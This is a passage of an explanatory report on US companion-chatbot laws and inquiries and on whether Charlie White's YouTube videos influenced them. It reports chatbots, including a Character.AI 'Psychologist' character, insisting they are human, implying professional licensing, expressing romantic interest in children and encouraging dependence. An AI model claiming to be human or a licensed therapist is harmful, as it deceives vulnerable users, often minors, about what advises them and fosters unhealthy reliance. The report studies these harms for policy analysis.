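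### A "Psychologist" under both laws

Suppose an adult in California talks to a Character.AI character called "Psychologist" in 2026. The character insists that it is human, while the line "This is A.I. and not a real person" stays on the screen. No court or regulator is known to have applied either law to such a conversation, so the following is analysis.

Character.AI almost certainly fits SB 243's definition, and the company is the operator even though a user wrote the character. The company could argue that it owes no notice because no reasonable person who saw that line would be misled. The user could argue that the character's insistence would mislead people anyway. This may not matter much, since the notice the law requires is roughly the one already there. The dispute would then be over whether the notice is "clear and conspicuous", which SB 243 does not define. Krietzberg's experience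 suggests that the 2024 notice would have had trouble meeting that standard, even apart from its weaker wording.

SB 243 requires the operator to disclose that the chatbot is not human but does not forbid the chatbot to contradict the disclosure, so a character can apparently keep claiming to be human if the notice is adequate. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, had criticised this combination in February 2025, writing that companies design chatbots to convey "a misleading sense of 'humanness'" despite the reminders. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) quotes the passage. The three-hour reminders would not apply to an adult, but the suicide protocol would if the conversation turned to suicide.

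AB 489 fills part of this gap. California requires psychologists to have a licence, so a character that uses the title while insisting that it is human implies that a licensed person is giving the advice. The statute has no exception for a disclaimer elsewhere on the screen, but the company could still argue that the disclaimer removes that implication. It could also argue that a user chose the title, but that is a weak defence because the law covers whoever deploys the system.

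The user would have to rely on a licensing board to act. AB 489 would not apply if the character were called "Best Friend" and made the same claim to be human.

### The FTC inquiry and the Senate hearing

In June 2025, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. The coalition argued that the companies were enabling the unlicensed practice of medicine.

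On 11 September 2025 the FTC opened a broader inquiry into chatbots that act as companions, concentrating on children and teenagers. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders asked how the companies:

- make money from users' engagement;
- develop and approve characters;
- test for harm before and after release;
- inform users and parents about risks;
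- enforce age limits;
- use personal information from conversations.

The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. A company must answer, but the FTC would need a separate case to fine it or make it change a product, and may open one if the answers give it reason to. These studies can take years. The FTC ordered social media and video companies to answer questions in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. As of December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the FTC has published any findings on chatbots.

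On 16 September 2025, five days after the FTC's orders, Megan Garcia, Matthew Raine and the mother of J.F. testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. No court had tested their allegations. The following month, Hawley introduced a federal bill to regulate companion chatbots.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to Character Technologies, OpenAI and other developers. The Assembly committee's analysis reproduces their list of reports from parents, which includes chatbots claiming, in conversations with children, to be real humans who feel abandoned. The attorneys general asked for independent audits and for warnings that stay on the same screen as the text box. The letter was not legally binding, but attorneys general can sue, and Kentucky's did a month later.

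### California's second attempt

After the veto, Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure on children's use of chatbots. Other child-safety and civil society groups criticised the measure's contents and objected to an AI company helping to write its own rules. Children Now, an advocacy group, said the measure contained "numerous loopholes". The sponsors halted the effort, and legislators used its framework as a starting point for new bills.

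Newsom signed one of them, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Its official name is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, supported it.

The new law requires operators to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turns off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, trying to diagnose or treat a child, or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. They must also try to stop it from "claiming that the companion chatbot is sentient,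 conscious, capable of emotion, or human".

That last provision comes much closer to White's complaint than anything in SB 243, because it covers the chatbot's own words. It also avoids the main problem with AB 1064 by requiring reasonable measures rather than a product incapable of harm. But it protects only children, unless an operator chooses to treat all its users as children. A company that keeps minors out altogether, as Character.AI says it does for open-ended chat, has to check ages and publish an account of how it does so, which would not help the adult talking to "Psychologist".

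Legislators softened other parts of the bill over the summer. The June version required an operator to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of detecting a substantial risk. Under the final text, if a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, the operator may either notify the parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line, so Lecher's report that operators must alert parents is too strong. Legislators restored audits, but required them every two years instead of annually, with the first due by 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which would very probably include a business the size of Character.AI.

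Adam's Law also repeals SB 243's special duties towards known minors. The repeal appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the replacement duties. If so, California will not require three-hour reminders in the first half of 2027, though it will still require the general notice and the suicide protocol.

TechNet objected that legislators were replacing rules they had not had time to evaluate, since the first reports under SB 243 were not due until July 2027. That is a fair point about the evidence, although legislators would have learned little from those reports about how the chatbots behaved. Industry groups also complained that, under the definition of a companion chatbot, time limits would apply to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork.

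The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, objected that a proposed ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies was too vague to follow and might violate the First Amendment. The final law refers instead to "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", which is easier to understand but still leaves much to judgement.

The committee's staff argued that government may restrict an AI system that is "operating on its own", a phrase from the law professor Cass Sunstein. They cited Judge Conway's order as a rejection of Character.AI's First Amendment defence, although she had left the main question open. They also quoted Eugene Volokh and colleagues, who argued that people who carefully craft a model's output to reflect their own views may be speaking through it. Some Character.AI creators could make that claim, but most write so little that they would struggle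 to.

### Other states and Congress

Earlier in 2025, New York had enacted a companion chatbot law with safety and disclosure provisions similar to California's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). By July 2026, New York's legislature had passed another bill that drew on AB 1064's language, but it is unconfirmed whether the bill became law. Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, Eichen and Leong note. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states that year.

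Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that the state laws could create a patchwork of rules that is hard to comply with and does little for children. She writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards to age checks and bans. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that companies have sought wording in the state laws that would exempt some of their key products.

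Hawley's bill, the GUARD Act, is stricter than either California law. It would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime for a company's chatbot to solicit minors to harm themselves or to engage in sexually explicit conduct with them, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). It would also require chatbots to tell users of all ages that they are not human and have no professional credentials, so the adult in the "Psychologist" example would be told both.

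The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, with Garcia and Maria Raine attending. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* notes that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language too broad. BillSponsor, a legislative tracker, shows it on the Senate calendar from 11 May with no floor vote. Its status in December is unconfirmed.

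The House and Senate disagreed over other federal bills. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that the House passed a children's online safety package on 29 June. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, some of them on chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed a separate proposal, the CHATBOT Act, in Mullin's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026).

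Congress could also override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy, although the federal override he proposed would have exempted child-safety rules. The GUARD Act would let states enact their own protections, according to Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigned for the bill.

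Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were discussing a draft bill in September 2026 that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. It is unclear whether the bill would make an exception for companion chatbots. Without one, it could displace SB 243 and stop the main duties in Adam's Law from taking effect.

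## Did White's coverage shape public opinion or the law?

None of the laws, bills or inquiries of 2025 and 2026 is known to credit Charlie White, but his videos could still have had an effect. They may have reached a large audience, changed viewers' opinions of companion chatbots, or influenced courts and lawmakers, and each claim needs different evidence. View counts would show reach, ideally with the viewers' ages and countries. To show a change of opinion, a researcher would have to question viewers before and after they watched and compare them with similar people who hadn't watched. The best evidence of an effect on the law would be a complaint or bill analysis that cites him, or a lawyer or legislative aide who says his videos prompted them to act.

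### How many people the videos reached

The view counts for both videos are unknown. White's channel gets 151 million views a month, or about five million a day, and PetaPixel says he uploads daily. If both rates held steady, an average video would eventually collect about five million views. Those figures date from 2025 and 2026, and the Character.AI videos may have done much better or worse than average.

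Views are a poor measure of persuasion because they include repeat viewings, people who leave after a minute, and many people who already agree with the commentator. Subscriber numbers are also a poor measure of political influence. White started the channel in 2007, so some subscriptions may be many years old. People can subscribe from any country, and some subscribers are presumably too young to vote.

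Surveys of news habits give some idea of who White was likely to reach. The *News Influencers Fact Sheet* (2025), from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, gives the share of American adults who regularly get news from news influencers, meaning people with a large online following who regularly talk about current events. White fits that description reasonably well, although much of his channel covers games and internet culture. The fact sheet's 2025 figures come from a survey that August.

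| Age | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 21% | 21% |
| 18 to 29 | 37% | 38% |
| 30 to 49 | 26% | 23% |
| 50 to 64 | 15% | 16% |
| 65 and over | 7% | 8% |

Among the 18-to-29-year-olds who regularly get news this way, 77% said they mostly happen to come across it. So White could plausibly have reached people who would never have looked for a story about chatbot safety.

Pew's survey left out everyone under 18, the group at the centre of the dispute. EMARKETER's *News habits split by age as younger audiences favor social discovery* cites a Media Insight Project finding that 57% of 13-to-17-year-olds most often get news through social media, compared with 11% through national newspapers and magazines. *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (Matsa, 2026) reports that 39% of adults under 30 regularly get news on TikTok, up from 9% in 2020.

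Pew Research Center's *Young Adults and the Future of News* (2025) found that young adults also trusted information from social media as much as information from national news organisations. They may now trust news organisations more. Eddy's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) found that trust in news organisations had risen in every age group over the past year, while trust in social media had hardly changed.

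### Whether public opinion changed

No known poll asked the same question about companion chatbots and children both before and after October 2024, or asked people where they had first heard of the issue. The figures that campaigners quote most often don't measure opinion. Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, told senators on behalf of Common Sense Media that 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions and that over half used them regularly, but a teenager who uses a companion may approve of it, worry about it or both. Torney also cited a 2024 report in which seven in ten teenagers said they used AI chatbots but only 37% of their parents knew. Many parents could therefore have learned about the issue that year, but the figure doesn't show whether they did or from whom.

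White's effect would be hard to isolate even with well-designed polls from before and after his videos. Garcia's lawsuit, the New York Times story, Character.AI's new safety measures and the videos all came out in the same season, so any of them could have changed opinion between summer and winter. Pollsters would have needed to ask people what they had watched and read.

*What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit posts, is the nearest thing to a record of opinion over the whole period. It covers 1,628 posts about young people's use of AI companions, written between January 2023 and July 2026. Of these, 1,489 came from two forums for teenagers and the rest from six forums for parents. The researchers checked a language model's labels against their own, then used the model to sort the posts by theme.

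Teenagers raised attachment and dependence more often than any other risk, in 19% of their posts. Parents mentioned it about as often (16%) but were far more concerned about sexual content, which appeared in 47% of their posts and only 6% of teenagers'. White's complaint that people get attached to bots is therefore closer to the teenagers' main worry than to the parents'. But teenagers who use these apps, or whose friends do, can notice attachment without watching White's videos. They also described emotional support as a benefit more often than they raised attachment as a risk.

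These percentages combine three and a half years of posts by people who chose to write about the subject, so they can't show a shift in autumn 2024. But Berkane and colleagues have published the posts' identifiers, so another researcher could sort the posts by date, look for a change after October 2024 and count how many mention White.

### What experiments show about online creators

Without data on White's viewers, the best guide is research on other creators. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45, run between August and December 2024, when White made his videos. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. One group was assigned creators who talked mainly about politics, and another was assigned creators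 who mostly covered other subjects but occasionally raised a policy issue. The comparison groups included people who followed entirely non-political creators and people who received no recommendations.

Recommendations alone did little to change what people watched, so the main results come from participants who could earn $20 for answering each of nine quizzes correctly. The quizzes covered the creators' non-political content, so nobody was paid for absorbing a political message. These participants watched 11 to 15 videos from each creator on average. Around election time, their policy views were about 0.1 standard deviations further left than those of people who followed non-political creators. A shift of that size would move someone in the middle of the range past roughly 4% of the others. Part of the gap arose because the group with non-political creators moved to the right.

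The effect was small, but it appeared in participants' choices as well as their survey answers. When they chose which causes should receive a donation, the tilt towards liberal causes grew by about ten percentage points. They were no more likely to register, vote or protest.

Some of these results support the idea that White influenced his viewers. The mostly non-political creators shifted policy views about as much as the political ones did, with far fewer political videos, and their followers rated them as more informative and trustworthy. White, who talks about both games and lawsuits, is more like them than like a partisan commentator. Persuasion was also strongest among participants who felt most connected to the creators. Chmel and colleagues suggest that their estimates may be too low for real followers, who, like White's regular viewers, chose a creator without being offered money.

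Participants in the experiment watched between 55 and 75 videos over more than four months, while White made two about Character.AI, which is a strong reason to doubt that his videos changed opinion. If persuasion built up evenly with each video, the effect of two would be far too small to measure, but it may not build up evenly. Most people have heard arguments about the economy or the climate for years, while a viewer who had never thought about companion chatbots might have had no opinion to overcome. The experiment did not test such a new subject.

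Shorter exposure has also produced weaker results. *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?* (Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, 2026) reports a month-long experiment with young adults that, as Chmel and colleagues note, found no change in attitudes. White's videos plausibly introduced some viewers to the issue and changed a few minds, but there is no basis for estimating how many. The lack of effect on political participation also makes it less likely that his viewers pressed legislators for a law.

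### The trail in court and in Congress

White cannot have prompted the first lawsuit, because Garcia filed it the day before the Times story that set off the public debate. In her complaint, she also raised his central objection before he did, through a test of the "Mental Health Helper" character. Character.AI announced its first round of safety changes the day the Times story ran, so his videos are unlikely to have caused them.

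The parts of later documents checked so far show no sign of drawing on White. The first 31 pages of the 126-page Texas complaint by A.F. and A.R., from December 2024, do not mention him. They cite a letter on AI and child exploitation from 54 attorneys general and an August 2024 essay on "addictive intelligence" in MIT Technology Review. The table of contents also lists the plaintiffs' own tests of Character.AI's chatbots and a section accusing the company of practising psychotherapy without a licence.

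The first nine pages of Torney's Senate testimony don't cite White or any other YouTube commentator either. Torney relied on the New York Times, NPR, the Washington Post, CNBC, state attorneys general, the FTC and Common Sense Media's own research. In one passage, Torney came very close to White's argument, warning that AI companions "frequently claim to be real" and that this may make young users dependent on them. Torney illustrated the warning with a Character.AI conversation.

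It is unconfirmed whether White's name appears later in those two documents, or anywhere in Garcia's full complaint, the legislative analyses of SB 243 or the FTC's announcement of its inquiry. Even if it doesn't, he could have had influence, because a legislative aide who first heard about Character.AI from a YouTube video would probably still cite the Times.

Other explanations for the lawsuits and laws are much better documented. The Times was the first to report Garcia's suit, as Tech Policy Press notes, and the story spread quickly without White. By 9:37 a.m. on 23 October, Know Your Meme had created an entry naming the Times as the source. Common Sense Media (2024) warned the same day that chatbot companions could do "severe harm" without guardrails. Eleven months later, the Times story was the first source cited in Torney's testimony.

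Garcia has the strongest claim to have influenced what followed. She told the Senate that she was the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful death suit against an AI company over a suicide. J.F.'s mother, another plaintiff, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that "Megan Garcia gave me the courage to start my own court fight". Nobody is known to have said anything similar about White.

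Garcia's lawyers were also campaigning outside court. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project brought both her case and the Texas one. Meetali Jain, who directs the Tech Justice Law Project, discussed the case on a podcast on 7 November 2024, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024). In March 2025, Garcia's lawyers told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had turned a blind eye to chatbots modelled on dead teenagers. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026) reports that hundreds of people who blame chatbots for suicides, delusions or dependency have since contacted Jain. Those contacts gave the lawyers a supply of possible cases that can be explained without any YouTube video.

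In late August 2025, shortly before the final votes on SB 243, the Raines' lawsuit brought ChatGPT, a far more widely used product than Character.AI, into the debate. Senators had introduced the bill about seven months earlier, so the lawsuit was not the reason for it, but it may help explain the lopsided majorities in the final votes.

These explanations overlap. Garcia's lawsuit led to the Times's report, which gave White a story to discuss. Chmel and colleagues connect their results to the old theory of two-step flow of communication, in which news reaches much of the public through trusted people who pass it on. Most news influencers have to work this way, since 77% of those in a 2024 Pew Research Center study had never had any connection with a news organisation. White may well have carried the story to people the Times would have missed. That would have meaningfully raised public awareness,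 even if the lawsuits and bills would have gone ahead without him.

### The best case for White

White's audience probably overlapped with Character.AI's. More than half of the service's users were 24 or younger, and few of them were likely to read a 93-page complaint or watch a Senate hearing. Parents who learn about companion chatbots can restrict a child's phone, but White's warning could have helped young users themselves recognise what a character was doing in the middle of a conversation, even if it had no effect on any law.

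He also let viewers watch the behaviour for themselves. Bastos, of We Got This Covered, cited his videos in answer to people "who may believe these interactions are innocuous", and used his conversation with the "Psychologist" character as her main example. Her article is the only documented case of the videos influencing someone else's coverage, and a modest one. It suggests that the demonstration persuaded her that the problem was real, or gave her a good way to explain it.

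Others later used the same method. A 404 Media reporter asked Instagram's therapy chatbots for their credentials in 2025, and Hengesbach and Winters held long conversations with Character.AI's therapist characters in 2026. None of them is known to have got the idea from White. Asking a chatbot whether it is a real therapist is an obvious test, and Garcia's side thought of it before he did.

White's June 2025 video about AI-generated footage, "Are We Completely Cooked", is a better example of what he can do with a demonstration. It opened with an AI-generated White that a Reddit user had made, including the script and voice. White cropped out the watermark and zoomed in to hide the hands, which would have given the trick away, then revealed it about two minutes in. This video fooled the viewers themselves, whereas in the Character.AI video they had watched a chatbot try its claims on someone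 else. PetaPixel didn't report how many viewers were fooled, and nobody measured whether they became harder to fool afterwards.

The trick worked partly because his viewers were at ease with him. Most of them, he said, do not arrive "with the magnifying glass". Chmel and colleagues argue that such familiarity leads followers to accept a creator's claims with little scrutiny. This makes White more persuasive, whether his claims are sound or mistaken.

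A defamation trial in September 2024 dealt with how claims spread through repetition. In *Mitchell v. Jobst*, Billy Mitchell, a player known for his Donkey Kong and Pac-Man records, sued the YouTuber Karl Jobst over videos about him. White had released a video about Mitchell, "He's A Cheater", in January 2024. It was entered into evidence to illustrate the "grapevine effect", in which a claim travels beyond its first audience as other people repeat it, and White testified on the sixth day. The trial record shows White picking up a subject from elsewhere and passing it on to his audience, but the use of his video as evidence doesn't establish that he changed anyone's opinion of Mitchell.

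White did much the same with the Times story about Setzer, this time adding a test of his own. But lawyers in a defamation case have a reason to trace who repeated a claim, because wider repetition can mean greater damage to the plaintiff's reputation. The lawyers suing Character.AI had to prove what its chatbots did to particular children, so they would have had little reason to mention his videos, even if those videos brought the story to thousands of teenagers and parents.
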